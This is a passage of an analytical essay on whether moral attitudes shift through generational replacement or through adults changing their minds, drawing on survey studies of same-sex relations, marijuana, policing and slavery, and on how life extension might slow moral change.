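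One of Vaisey and Kiley's two settled models has the same weakness, because it lets the average answer change between waves. They also tried a stricter version that held the average constant, and it fit acceptably in 83 percent of cases. A large shared shift was therefore uncommon over those four-year periods, although this test could miss a shift of a few percentage points.

The method may give the wrong result for marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found consistent answers and only weak updating on legalization, and inferred that cohort replacement had driven most of the change in opinion. But Hout found that support rose mostly within cohorts. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) also show that support rose among people who took part in all three waves of the same panels. Replacement cannot explain that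 rise, because the group's membership was fixed. If most people became somewhat more favorable together, φ would not have captured the change.

The variance measure treats a shared shift differently. Lersch's equation includes an average trend, $\beta_1$, and Edelmann and colleagues count what it explains as change within people. But variance depends on the square of a distance, so even a large shared shift adds little. Suppose that everyone moves steadily in the same direction over a panel with many evenly spaced waves, and nobody's personal trend departs from the average. If the whole move equals $d$ standard deviations of the stable differences between people, then

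$$\omega = \frac{d^2/12}{1 + d^2/12}.$$

A move of half a standard deviation gives an ω of about 2 percent. A move of a full standard deviation gives about 8 percent, which is still below the median that Edelmann and colleagues report. Yet that would be a very large moral change, since someone who began in the exact middle would end with a view more favorable than 84 percent of people had held at the start. ω was designed to explain why people differ from one another, and it works for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how far a whole society has moved. Measuring that requires the averages themselves, as in Firebaugh's decomposition.

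Neither method reveals how many people changed. Keskintürk and colleagues write the average change in a panel as the product of three things:

$$\text{average change} = R \times S \times D$$

$R$ is the share of people who changed, $S$ is how far they moved on average, and $D$ is the share of them who moved up minus the share who moved down. On a 100-point scale, the average rises by 6 points if everyone moves up by 6, if a tenth of the people move up by 60, or if half the people move by 20, with four in five of them going up and the rest going down.

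Survey answers contain error, so a researcher can't simply count the people whose answers changed. Keskintürk and colleagues instead simulated many combinations of the three quantities and kept those that produced data resembling the real survey. For marijuana, very different combinations fit the data. Large parts of the population may have become somewhat more favorable to legalization, or a small group may have switched sides completely. The researchers could identify which individuals had changed only under very narrow conditions.

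### The impressionable years

If adults change so little, their differences must have arisen earlier. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin compared two accounts of how people become less open to changing their views as they age. In the "impressionable years" account, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but this openness then drops quickly and stays low. In the "increasing persistence" account, people become a little more resistant every year of their lives. Krosnick and Alwin used election surveys in which the same Americans were interviewed more than once, and their results favored the impressionable years account.

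Kiley and Vaisey's results are more mixed. Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older people, with the young changing more in most cases. All evidence of updating disappeared after age thirty on whether people can be trusted, whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, whether companies should make special efforts to promote women, and whether one is liberal or conservative. Krosnick and Alwin would expect this pattern. On government spending on health care, older people still updated, but less than younger people did, which fits the more gradual account.

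Older people updated more on eight of the 22 questions, including whether suicide is acceptable after bankruptcy and whether aging parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think seriously about such things until later in life. The other 86 questions showed no consistent difference by age.

Surveys that start at eighteen miss much of this period, but the National Study of Youth and Religion first interviewed its participants as teenagers. Keskintürk analyzed four waves of the study in *Religious Belief Alignment* (2022) and found that as participants got older, their religious beliefs changed more slowly and became more closely connected to one another. Connected beliefs may be harder to revise one at a time, though the analysis doesn't establish that this is why change slows down.

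College may also help to settle opinions that other people go on forming at work or in their families. Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a college degree, and on more than 80 percent of the General Social Survey questions, change made up a larger share of the variation among those without a degree. For liberal or conservative identity, the share was almost four times as large. Graduates also differ from other people in age, class and much else, so the comparison can't establish that college causes the difference.

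### Closed minds or quiet lives

Adults' views may be so stable because adults have become less willing or able to change, or because they seldom meet anything that would change them. Edelmann and colleagues leave the question open. The answer matters for any forecast, since a new environment might change adults' views under the second explanation but not under the first.

Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, studied six upheavals of ordinary life: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. He used four long-running panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and 40 measures of political belief, including views on immigration, redistribution and the roles of men and women. To separate the effect of an event from changes that would have happened anyway, he used a difference-in-differences design,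 which compares how people's views changed after the event with how views changed over the same period among people who had not gone through it.

None of the six events had a substantive effect on people's political views, regardless of their age at the time or their interest in politics. This counts against the idea that adults' opinions are stable only because their circumstances are. It also counts against one reading of Lersch's results, that new social roles drive the lasting trends. Other experiences may have more effect, though the known effects are modest. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study by Miloš Broćić and Andrew Miles in which a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifted people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with having no degree, the largest effect in that study.

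Losing a job also isn't a moral argument, and adults may hear few of those. In *What're You Talking About?* (2025), Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey asked 2,117 American adults how often they discussed the issues behind 88 General Social Survey questions. Most people discussed most of the issues less than once or twice a year, and the most common answer was "not at all" in the past year. Religion and political leaders came up much more often. Adults' views look settled on many questions that few of them discuss regularly, so we don't know what they would think after regular discussion.

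A better test is an event that reaches people of all ages at once. *Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) examined how non-Hispanic white Americans' views of the police changed after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 and mass protests followed. The main data came from a weekly survey that covered 312,954 of them before and after the killing. Their views became more unfavorable in every age group, but by very different amounts.

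| Age | Change toward an unfavorable view of the police (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0.36 |
| 25–34 | 0.18 |
| 35–49 | 0.10 |
| 50 and over | 0.05 |

The steady decline with age looks more like views gradually becoming harder to change than like views suddenly becoming fixed at twenty-five, although these figures cover only the initial response. Young Democrats and independents kept their more critical view for the remaining half year of the weekly survey, while older people drifted back toward their earlier views. In a smaller panel of 1,507 people, interviewed in 2016, 2020 and 2024, the change among young Democrats and independents was still visible four years later.

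Keskintürk explains this by the number of considerations a person already has in mind. A sixty-year-old has decades of impressions of the police, so one more makes little difference once the event is out of the news. A nineteen-year-old has few, so the same event can become the basis for their later views of the police. This explanation is close to Mannheim's "fresh contact", but it includes a mechanism that researchers can test.

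Among people aged 18 to 24, Democrats shifted by 0.56 standard deviations, independents by 0.36 and Republicans by only 0.04. Young Republicans also became more critical of the police at first, but they soon returned to their party's usual position. The event therefore divided young people from each other as well as from older people, and its long-run effect on average opinion will depend partly on how many young people fall on each side. It is also too early to say that even the young Democrats changed for life, because people who were nineteen in 2020 were only twenty-three at the last interview, still within the years when their views should be easiest to change again.

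## Which moral changes came through replacement and which through changed minds?

Since adults' moral views usually change so little, we might expect large shifts in opinion to come mainly through replacement. Attitudes to same-sex relations are the best-documented exception. In 1973, 11.8 percent of Americans told the General Social Survey that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all." In 2018, 58.3 percent did. Kranjac and Wagmiller used Firebaugh's method to split this rise into its two parts, both for the whole 45 years and for three shorter periods. Their results, in percentage points, were:

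| Period | Total change | Change within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounts for 57.9 percent of the rise and replacement for 37.0 percent. The remaining 5.1 percent is assigned to neither because opinion didn't move in a straight line. The paper gives the total rise as 37.0 points in one sentence, but this must be a mistake, since only 47.0 fits those shares.

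Replacement raised acceptance by about 0.3 to 0.5 points a year in all three periods. Change within cohorts varied far more, from −0.3 points a year before 1991 to +0.9 in the next period and +1.3 after 2002. Acceptance would have risen slowly through replacement alone, but it rose fast because people changed their minds. Between 1991 and 2018, acceptance rose 43.5 points, of which replacement contributed 13.1. At that pace, replacement alone would have taken about 90 years to produce the whole rise.

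The split between replacement and changed minds depends somewhat on the question. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all," replacement's share rose to 44.6 percent. For same-sex marriage, Baunach's *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (2011) attributed about a third of the change to replacement and two thirds to change within cohorts.

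Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that cohorts became less accepting before 1991 as they aged. But Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, followed each generation separately and found that all of them began to grow more accepting around 1992, when the three he compares averaged about 60, 40 and 20 years old. Aging can't explain a change that began at the same time in people of such different ages, so it was a period effect. The share of all adults who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4 percent in 1991 to 66.1 percent in 1993.

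Rosenfeld also found that across 483 attitude questions in the General Social Survey, opinion moved by an average of 0.34 points a year, and by less than 0.97 points on 95 percent of them. Support for same-sex marriage rose much faster, by 1.76 points a year, from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. Support for legal abortion when a woman can't afford more children fell only slightly, from 48.9 percent in 1972 to 43.9 percent in 2016. A general drift toward liberal views therefore can't explain the change on same-sex marriage, because it would have raised support for abortion too.

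### Why adults changed their minds about same-sex relations

One explanation is personal contact. In *Newsweek* polls that Rosenfeld analyzed, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 percent in 1985 to 67.0 percent in 2008, almost certainly because more gay people came out. Contact may reduce prejudice against gay people more than it reduces other prejudices because people often get to know someone before learning that the person is gay. In Rosenfeld's model, someone who would otherwise have a 35 percent chance of supporting same-sex marriage has a 53 percent chance if they have a gay friend.

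That figure compares different people, and gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be supportive. Rosenfeld controlled for party, region, generation and other predictors of support, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. There was also a long gap between the two changes. The share of Americans with a gay friend passed half around 1995, about 17 years before support for same-sex marriage did. Rosenfeld interprets the gap as a sign that contact may have worked slowly, but it could also mean that contact wasn't enough by itself.

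Public figures may have mattered too. In 1992 Bill Clinton campaigned for president on a promise to let gay people serve in the military, and his convention speech included them in a common America. No major-party nominee had done anything similar, and opinion turned at about the same time. Rosenfeld considers this suggestive, but not proof that Clinton caused the turn. As president, Clinton signed a law that blocked federal recognition of same-sex marriages, yet opinion kept softening. In *Explaining the Growing Support for Gay and Lesbian Equality Since 1990*, Keleher and Smith report that the share answering "always wrong" had fallen to 57 percent by 2004. If Clinton's words had an effect, they probably started the change rather than sustained it.

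Money is an unlikely explanation, because in the early 1990s the leading national groups opposed to gay rights raised more than ten times as much as the leading groups in favor.

Kranjac and Wagmiller discuss two further causes, a new framing of the debate and changes in the law. Campaigners increasingly presented same-sex marriage as a civil rights issue, which allowed religious people to support legalizing it without giving up their beliefs about sex. Experiments provide some support for this explanation, since people became more accepting after reading appeals that challenged the idea that gay rights are a religious issue.

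Legalizing same-sex marriage can't have started the change, because cohorts were already becoming more accepting a decade before Massachusetts became the first state to allow it in 2004. But legalization may have sped the change up. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose from 49.3 percent in 2014 to 58.3 percent in 2018, and the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Kranjac and Wagmiller also cite evidence of a backlash, with hostility growing among some residents of states that had not legalized it themselves.

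To test such explanations, researchers need to follow the same people over time. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) uses a panel of 1,378 American adults who answered the same question in 2008, 2014 and 2016. They could support full marriage rights, only civil unions or domestic partnerships, or no legal recognition. Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points. Nobody joined the panel after 2008, so replacement did not contribute to this rise.

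Lee and Mutz compared each person's answers with the same person's answers in earlier survey waves, so differences in upbringing or temperament can't explain their results. People who at first knew of no gay friends or relatives but later knew of one became more than 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. People also became more supportive when they went to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians, or gained more education.

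These effects are large, but few people went through the changes that produce them. The share with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64.0 to 71.3 percent during the panel. Lee and Mutz multiplied each effect by the average change in its cause. Contact contributed the most, but contact, religion and education together explained only about 4 of the 13 points.

Contact could also partly result from changed views, since a gay relative may come out to someone whose views have softened. Lee and Mutz fitted a second model that allowed for influence in both directions, and contact still had an effect.

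They then tested whether leaders and laws had influenced people's views. They found no evidence that Democrats or Black Americans changed their views more because of Barack Obama's support for same-sex marriage, that Catholics did because of Pope Francis, or that people did in states that had recently legalized same-sex marriage. But these tests can only detect an influence that affected some groups more than others. If a court ruling, a television series or a new way of talking about marriage changed everyone's views by the same amount, the model would attribute that change to the year of the interview.

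Much of the other nine points may have come in this way, because support rose at similar rates among men and women, younger and older people, and Southerners and other Americans. Republicans moved faster than Democrats, who were more supportive to begin with. Earlier polls had shown a less even pattern. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) reported that younger generations had become more accepting of homosexuality over the previous ten years, while older generations had changed little.

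We therefore have good evidence that contact changed some people's minds, but most of the shift among adults has no established cause.

### Where replacement did more

The change in attitudes toward same-sex relations is not typical. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) asked whether the year of the interview or the person's date of birth better predicts an American's views. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey summarize the results as showing that most beliefs stayed fairly stable within cohorts, so replacement is the better general account of how views change.

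About four million Americans turn 18 each year, or roughly 1.6 percent of adults. If support for something is 20 points higher among them than among the people who die, replacement raises overall support by about 0.3 points a year. That is enough to explain most trends, since the median question in Rosenfeld's analysis moved by only 0.24 points a year. Replacement would need a gap of about 60 points to move opinion by a full point a year. A faster trend than that almost certainly involves people changing their minds, while a slow one could come from replacement or changed minds.

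Firebaugh and Davis (1988) found that both replacement and individual change reduced racial prejudice among white Americans between 1972 and 1984. But the surveys they used began after a period of much faster change. Rosenfeld found that white Americans' views on whether Black people could live in any neighborhood changed sharply between 1964 and 1976, and that some attitudes to civil rights changed faster in those years than support for same-sex marriage did later. Many white adults probably changed their minds during the civil rights movement, before the General Social Survey began. The same may be true of attitudes to laws against intermarriage.

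*Did Growing Up In The 1960's Leave a Permanent Mark* (Davis, 2002) helps explain why replacement had an effect. Davis took 28 questions from surveys between 1972 and 1998 and grouped people by the year they turned 16. He then adjusted for their education, their parents' education, number of siblings, whether they grew up on a farm and whether their mother worked. Among people who turned 16 before 1950, later cohorts were generally no more liberal on race after these adjustments. They had seemed more tolerant because they had more schooling and fewer came from farms.

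Later cohorts were more liberal on family life and the roles of men and women, even after the adjustments. For example, disagreement with the idea that women should leave running the country to men rose by about 4 points for each decade of birth. Replacement therefore changed these views partly through the spread of education and smaller families, and partly through something else about growing up later. Individual change also contributed substantially to the shift in views on gender roles, as Firebaugh's decomposition for 1972 to 1988 showed.

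Replacement can also eventually stop changing opinion, if new cohorts no longer differ from the ones before them. Before any adjustment, people who turned 16 in the 1960s gave more liberal answers on all 28 questions than those who turned 16 in the 1950s. But the next group was less liberal than the 1960s group on 18 of them. Davis also cites a study by Steeh and Schuman, who found little difference in racial attitudes among white Americans who came of age in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s.

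In Europe, the best-known case is what the political scientist Ronald Inglehart called *postmaterialism*, the tendency to put things like free speech and a say in decisions ahead of order and stable prices. Inglehart argued that people who grow up in security acquire these priorities when young and tend to keep them, so the priorities spread as postwar cohorts replace older ones. Davis reanalyzed figures that Abramson and Inglehart published in 1995 for eight countries. Postmaterialism rose in nearly a straight line from one cohort to the next, and no cohort consistently departed from that line. This fits slow replacement, but not the popular idea that a war or a boom gives one generation distinctive values for life.

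Even an extreme upbringing may not have a permanent effect. Davis describes a study by Weil of West Germans who turned 21 between 1933 and 1949. They were at first less attached to democratic values than other West Germans, but the difference shrank over time.

### Do views on hard-to-discuss subjects change mainly through replacement?

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey looked for a rule to predict whether views on an issue change through replacement or through changed minds. They expected people to rethink a subject less often if it is hard to talk about, either because it is central to how they see the world or because they rarely hear what others think about it. Views on such subjects should therefore change mostly through replacement.

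The researchers took 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They then asked 802 people from these countries, recruited online, to rate from 1 to 10 how difficult most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the most difficult in most countries. Swedes also gave high ratings to race and immigration, and Argentines to corruption.

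Answers to questions that were hard to discuss did not clearly change more or less than answers to easy ones, but they had a higher τ. This ratio is near 1 when birth cohort alone predicts answers almost as well as a model in which cohorts also change their answers over time. A question that was one standard deviation harder to discuss had a predicted τ about 0.15 higher, and this difference varied little between countries. Questions with a low τ were mostly about raising children and confidence in institutions. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts changed around the time of the trials of the former military rulers.

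The effect is modest, and the raters were not a representative sample of any country. Across the eight countries, opinion changed most consistently on homosexuality, and the τ for that subject tended to be high, at about 0.67 in the United States. This appears to contradict Kranjac and Wagmiller's finding that most of the American change happened within cohorts.

Both results can be right, because τ doesn't measure shares of a trend. Suppose acceptance rises by 0.60 points for each survey year and 0.42 points for each later year of birth, as Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate for the whole period. Suppose also that the surveys are spread evenly over 45 years and that ages in each survey have a standard deviation of 17 years. Then τ is about 0.83, although more than half of the trend comes from people changing their minds.

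This happens for two reasons. Large differences between cohorts help predict answers in every survey, whether or not they contribute much to the trend. People born later are also more likely to appear in later surveys, so a model that uses only birth year captures some of the change that happened within cohorts. The study therefore shows that birth year predicts people's views on difficult subjects especially well, but it is weaker evidence that adults don't change their minds about those subjects.

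### The reversal since the early 2020s

After two decades of growth, American support for gay rights has fallen. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 65 percent of adults favored legal same-sex marriage in May 2026, down from 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. The share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 62 percent, and the share who said the same of changing one's gender fell from 46 percent in 2021 to 38 percent.

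Support fell more steeply for laws against discrimination toward gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in jobs, housing and public accommodations. It dropped from 80 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2026, according to *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026), by the polling organization Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI).

Replacement can't explain a fall of 12 points in four years. About 6 percent of adults turned 18 in that time. Even if all of them had opposed these laws, and everyone they replaced had supported them, support would have fallen only about 6 points. Most of the drop must therefore have come from adults who changed their answers, unless the samples changed in some unusual way.

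Republicans account for most of the changes that Gallup found. Their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 percent. The share of Republicans who found changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22 percent in 2021 to 5 percent. Some of this could reflect people switching parties, which would change each party's figures even if nobody changed their mind. But party switching can't explain the fall among all adults.

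Differences between cohorts have also changed. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), based on more than 22,000 interviews in 2025, compares age groups with the same age groups ten years earlier.

| | Ages 18–29, 2015 | Ages 18–29, 2025 | Ages 65+, 2015 | Ages 65+, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor same-sex marriage | 71% | 67% | 41% | 61% |
| Favor nondiscrimination laws | 80% | 70% | 61% | 74% |

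About five-sixths of the youngest group in 2025 were too young to be in it in 2015, so the fall in support among the young is mostly a difference between two sets of people at the same age. The change varied by party. Support for nondiscrimination laws fell from 74 to 50 percent among young Republicans. On marriage, young Democrats became more supportive, young Republicans stayed about the same, and support among young independents fell from 75 to 64 percent.

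Some young people probably changed their minds too. PRRI's *Young Americans' Views on LGBTQ Rights Over Time* reports that the share of under-30s who opposed letting businesses refuse to serve gay people on religious grounds fell from 69 percent in 2021 to 61 percent in 2024. Over three years, about a quarter of a twelve-year age group is replaced. For replacement alone to produce the 8-point fall, the share opposed would have to be 32 points lower among the newcomers than among those who had turned 30.

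Researchers disagree about how far young people have turned against gay rights. The working paper *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* reports that bias against several groups increased after falling from 2007 to 2020. In a newspaper article, the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel said that anti-gay bias had risen by around 10 percent in four years, especially among the youngest adults. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) reply that polls show a somewhat different pattern, with young men and young women holding quite different views.

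Because the age gap has narrowed, generational replacement may not raise support as much as it once did, even if the recent fall stops. In 2015 the youngest adults were 30 points more likely than the oldest to favor same-sex marriage, so replacement raised support each year as older adults died and younger people turned 18. By 2025 the gap was 6 points. On nondiscrimination laws the oldest group was 4 points more supportive than the youngest, so replacement may now slightly reduce support for those laws. Replacement would restore the earlier growth only if new cohorts were again clearly more favorable than the oldest ones.

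The losses are still small compared with the earlier gains. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022 and has since fallen by 6. Adults have also moved in this direction before, when cohorts became less accepting of same-sex relations between 1973 and 1991.

### What can we infer about changes before surveys?

Surveys can provide some evidence about attitudes from before they began. Davis's respondents included people who had turned 16 as early as 1917, and he inferred from their answers that racial tolerance grew very little in the United States before the end of the Second World War. This inference is sound only if the differences between cohorts lasted for decades. If older cohorts had caught up with younger ones by the 1970s, as Weil found in West Germany, the interviews would not show that the younger ones had started out more tolerant.

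No one who lived through the abolition of slavery in the British Empire is alive to interview. British opponents of the slave trade founded a national committee in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire. Someone who was 21 in 1787 would have been 67 by then, and most adults of 1787 had died. The period was long enough for replacement to have caused most of the change in opinion, but this doesn't show that it did.

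Shorter periods are more informative. Parliament received about 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792. Too few people died and grew up in four years to account for that increase, so people who were already adults must have started to act differently. Their views may not have changed, though, because many of those who signed in 1792 may have disliked the trade for years before a campaigner brought them a petition.

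Some people did change their minds about the slave trade. John Newton, who had captained slave ships in the 1750s, published an attack on the trade in 1788. But people who write about their change of heart are unusual, so we can't estimate from Newton how many others changed their minds.

Votes in Parliament look more promising, but the records are incomplete. The House of Commons rejected a bill against the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 and passed one by 283 to 16 in 1807. To separate members who switched sides from new members who replaced opponents, we would need complete lists of who voted each way, and official lists begin only in 1836. Even complete lists would cover only a few hundred powerful men, whose votes also depended on party, money and the war with France.

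A law can also change without a matching change in public opinion. The 1833 act came a year after a reform that changed who could elect the House of Commons, and soon after a major uprising by enslaved people in Jamaica. In the United States, slavery ended after a civil war, so abolition there is little evidence that white Southerners had changed their minds. The "average view" also depends on whom we count. Enslaved people had good reason to oppose slavery from the start, and a history of persuasion or replacement among free citizens leaves them out.

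We can therefore rule out replacement as the cause of the sudden growth in petitioning, but we can't say how much of the decline in support for slavery came from replacement and how much from changed minds. The evidence doesn't support confident claims that moral argument brought about abolition, or that abolition had to wait for a generation to die.

The table below compares how fast each attitude changed and whether it probably changed through replacement or changed minds. The figures for intermarriage and working wives come from Davis's 1998 study, and those for marijuana come from Hout. Each speed is an average over the years shown. Because the questions differ, small differences in speed mean little.

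| Issue | Years | Likely main route | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations "not wrong at all," US | 1973–1991 | Replacement, nearly canceled by change within cohorts | +0.2 |
| Same-sex relations "not wrong at all," US | 1991–2018 | Changed minds, with help from replacement | +1.6 |
| Support for same-sex marriage, US | 1988–2016 | Changed minds (about two thirds up to 2006) | +1.8 |
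| Support for legal marijuana, US | 2006–2018 | Changed minds | +2.4 |
| Opposition to laws against intermarriage, white Americans | 1972–1996 | Probably both | +1.0 |
| Approval of married women having jobs, US | 1972–1996 | Both | +0.7 |
| Legal abortion for a woman who can't afford more children, US | 1972–2016 | Little net change | −0.1 |
| Support for LGBTQ nondiscrimination laws, US | 2022–2026 | Changed minds | −3.0 |
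| Changing one's gender "morally acceptable," US | 2021–2026 | Probably changed minds | −1.6 |
| Postmaterialist values, Western Europe | Since the 1970s | Probably replacement | No comparable figure |
| Opposition to slavery, Britain | 1787–1833 | Unknown | Unknown |

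## What would slower turnover of generations do to moral change?

If moral change depends partly on older people dying, medicine that kept people alive much longer might slow it down. The bioethicist Gyngell (2015), in *The ethics of human life extension*, argues that radical increases in life expectancy could make humanity less adaptable, and that this "may impede moral progress." Koplin and Gyngell give a fuller version of the argument in The Conversation. It has five premises:

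1. Longer lives would make the population grow, so people would need to have fewer children, and generations would turn over more slowly.
2. People form their moral views when they are young, and later tend to notice evidence that supports those views.
3. People with old views would stay in positions of power.
4. Our moral views are probably badly wrong in ways we can't yet see, just as earlier societies were wrong about slavery.
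5. New generations are more likely than old ones to notice such mistakes and correct them.

Koplin and Gyngell conclude that slower generational turnover could delay the correction of our own moral catastrophes. They apply this conclusion only to extreme life extension, and say they would personally welcome another 20 or even 50 years of life.

They leave the premise about new generations mostly unstated, but the argument fails without it. If newcomers are no better than their elders, slower turnover delays bad changes as much as good ones. By 2025, for example, the youngest American adults were slightly less likely than the oldest to support laws against anti-gay discrimination. Anyone who favors those laws should be glad if that particular replacement takes longer. (Some people also value turnover for its own sake, which is a separate question.)

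People who want to do as much good as possible with limited money have a similar debate. In *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future*, Barnett (2020) lists slower change in values among the likely effects of curing aging, but doubts that moral progress depends on generations dying.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much difference longer lives could make. Suppose that the same number of people turn 18 every year, that they all live for another $L$ years, and that nobody ever changes their mind. Each year's newcomers are $b$ points more favorable to some practice than the previous year's. The average adult turned 18 $L/2$ years ago, so

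$$\text{average opinion} = \text{newest cohort's opinion} - \frac{bL}{2}.$$

The newest cohort's opinion rises by $b$ points a year. For any given lifespan, the gap between it and the average is constant, so average opinion also rises by $b$ points a year. Longer lives widen the gap. If $b$ is 0.5 and people die at 78, then $L$ is 60 and the average is 15 points behind the newest cohort. If people die at 138, $L$ is 120 and the average is 30 points behind. Once the population has adjusted to the longer lifespan, average opinion rises as fast as before, but it reaches each level 30 years later than it would have.

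Moral change slows while the population adjusts to longer lives. If a treatment stopped all deaths for 60 years, until the oldest people were 138, how opinion changed in that time would depend on how many young people were still joining the population.

| Over 60 years | Rise in average opinion |
|---|---|
| Deaths and newcomers continue as before | 30 points |
| No deaths, the usual number of newcomers | 15 points |
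| No deaths, half the usual number of newcomers | 10 points |
| No deaths, no newcomers | 0 points |

The pace halves if the usual number of young people keep joining the population while deaths are paused. Young people still raise the average by joining, but old people no longer raise it by dying. The adult population also doubles, which is why Koplin and Gyngell expect people to have fewer children. In a society that allowed no growth, replacement would stop until deaths resumed, because there would be no newcomers.

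In the model so far, views improve a little with every cohort, but a moral discovery may work differently. Suppose that one cohort reaches adulthood 30 points more favorable than everyone before it, perhaps because schools start teaching something new, and that later cohorts stay at that level. Replacement alone would then take 60 years to bring the new view to all adults if people die at 78, and 120 years if they die at 138. This case is closer to what Koplin and Gyngell fear, because a society that had recognized a serious wrong would take twice as long to leave the old view behind.

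Adults do change their minds, however, which limits how much slower turnover would hold back moral change. Replacement contributed 8.2 points to the rise in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations between 2002 and 2018. If deaths had stopped and that contribution had halved, acceptance would have risen by about 22.5 points instead of 26.6. Between 1973 and 1991, when adults were becoming less accepting, the same calculation gives a rise of about 1 point instead of 3.5. Slower turnover therefore matters most when adults aren't changing their minds, or are changing them for the worse.

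### Do people over sixty change their minds?

The sociologists Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler (2007) tested the common belief that old people are set in their ways. They compared people aged 60 and over with people aged 18 to 39, using 25 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2004, with 46,510 respondents. The questions covered the roles of women and Black Americans, civil liberties for unpopular groups, and private matters such as sex and the right to die. According to Newswise's *Aging makes us more liberal not more conservative*, both groups changed their views, but the older group changed more, usually toward greater tolerance.

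People keep turning 60, so the views of "the over-60s" can change even if nobody in the group changes their mind. Danigelis and colleagues separated this turnover from change within cohorts, which is the subject of their main results. The Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008) reports that older people were nearly three times as likely as younger ones to have moved from blaming Black Americans' problems on personal failings, such as a lack of motivation, toward blaming discrimination and poor education. *Old Dogs, New Opinions* (Conner 2008) notes that older people became more tolerant of free speech for unpopular groups, while people under 40 became less tolerant of it.

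This is good evidence against the idea that moral views stop changing in old age, but it doesn't show that older people are more open-minded than younger ones. Older people started with far more conservative views, so they had further to move. Both groups also became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. Part of the shift may have come from uneven death rates.

The panel studies, in which most adults barely changed, don't necessarily contradict this result, because they could miss a shift that a whole cohort shared. Older people may also respond more to decades of gradual change than to a single event. The killing of George Floyd, for example, hardly changed how people over 50 viewed the police.

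### Aging or experience

We can't assume that people of 130 would behave like people of 70. In a reply to Barnett, Will Bradshaw, who had worked in aging research, says people might become less flexible as they get older both because their brains age and because they have already learned a great deal. A treatment that kept the brain young would remove only the first cause.

Keskintürk gives the second kind of explanation for why Floyd's death changed older people's views so little, which is that they already had many impressions of the police. If that is right, a healthy 130-year-old would be even harder to persuade than a 70-year-old is today. But Barnett mentions evidence that the aging process itself makes people more prejudiced and closed-minded, in which case treating it should help. Bradshaw doubts that anyone knows how much each reason contributes.

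Two other considerations favor longer lives. Someone who expects to live another 80 years has more reason to explore new ideas than someone who expects to live another five, because they have more time to benefit from them. Slow changes in a person's views would also have longer to add up. At the average pace Lersch found, someone who kept drifting in one direction would move about 0.8 standard deviations in 120 years of adult life, though few people are likely to be so consistent, and the drift might not be an improvement.

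The rapid shift on same-sex relations shows that death isn't necessary for moral change. It is much less clear that, if people lived longer, adults would change their minds enough to make up for the lost generational replacement. They did so on same-sex relations after 1991, but their views on abortion hardly moved over more than four decades.

### Did scientists have to die?

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die rather than change their minds. Opponents can also hold a field back by controlling jobs, money or attention. Researchers have tested both possibilities in science, where publications record who accepted an idea and when.

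David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested whether younger scientists accepted Darwin's theory sooner. An article in Hektoen International describes how they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869, and concludes that age had no influence. The detailed results fit Planck's view slightly better than that conclusion suggests. Among the scientists who accepted evolution by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so, but the small minority who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average. Most of the scientists accepted evolution within a decade, too short a time for one generation to replace another.

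Older scientists may sometimes be the first to accept a new theory. Peter Messeri (1988) studied the publications of 96 North American earth scientists during the rise of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large moving plates. Most geologists rejected moving continents in the early 1960s. The few who had adopted the idea by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. After strong new evidence appeared in 1966 and 1967, the age difference shrank and then reversed. Messeri's explanation is that backing an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists have less to lose. The same could be true of unpopular moral views, though Messeri did not study them.

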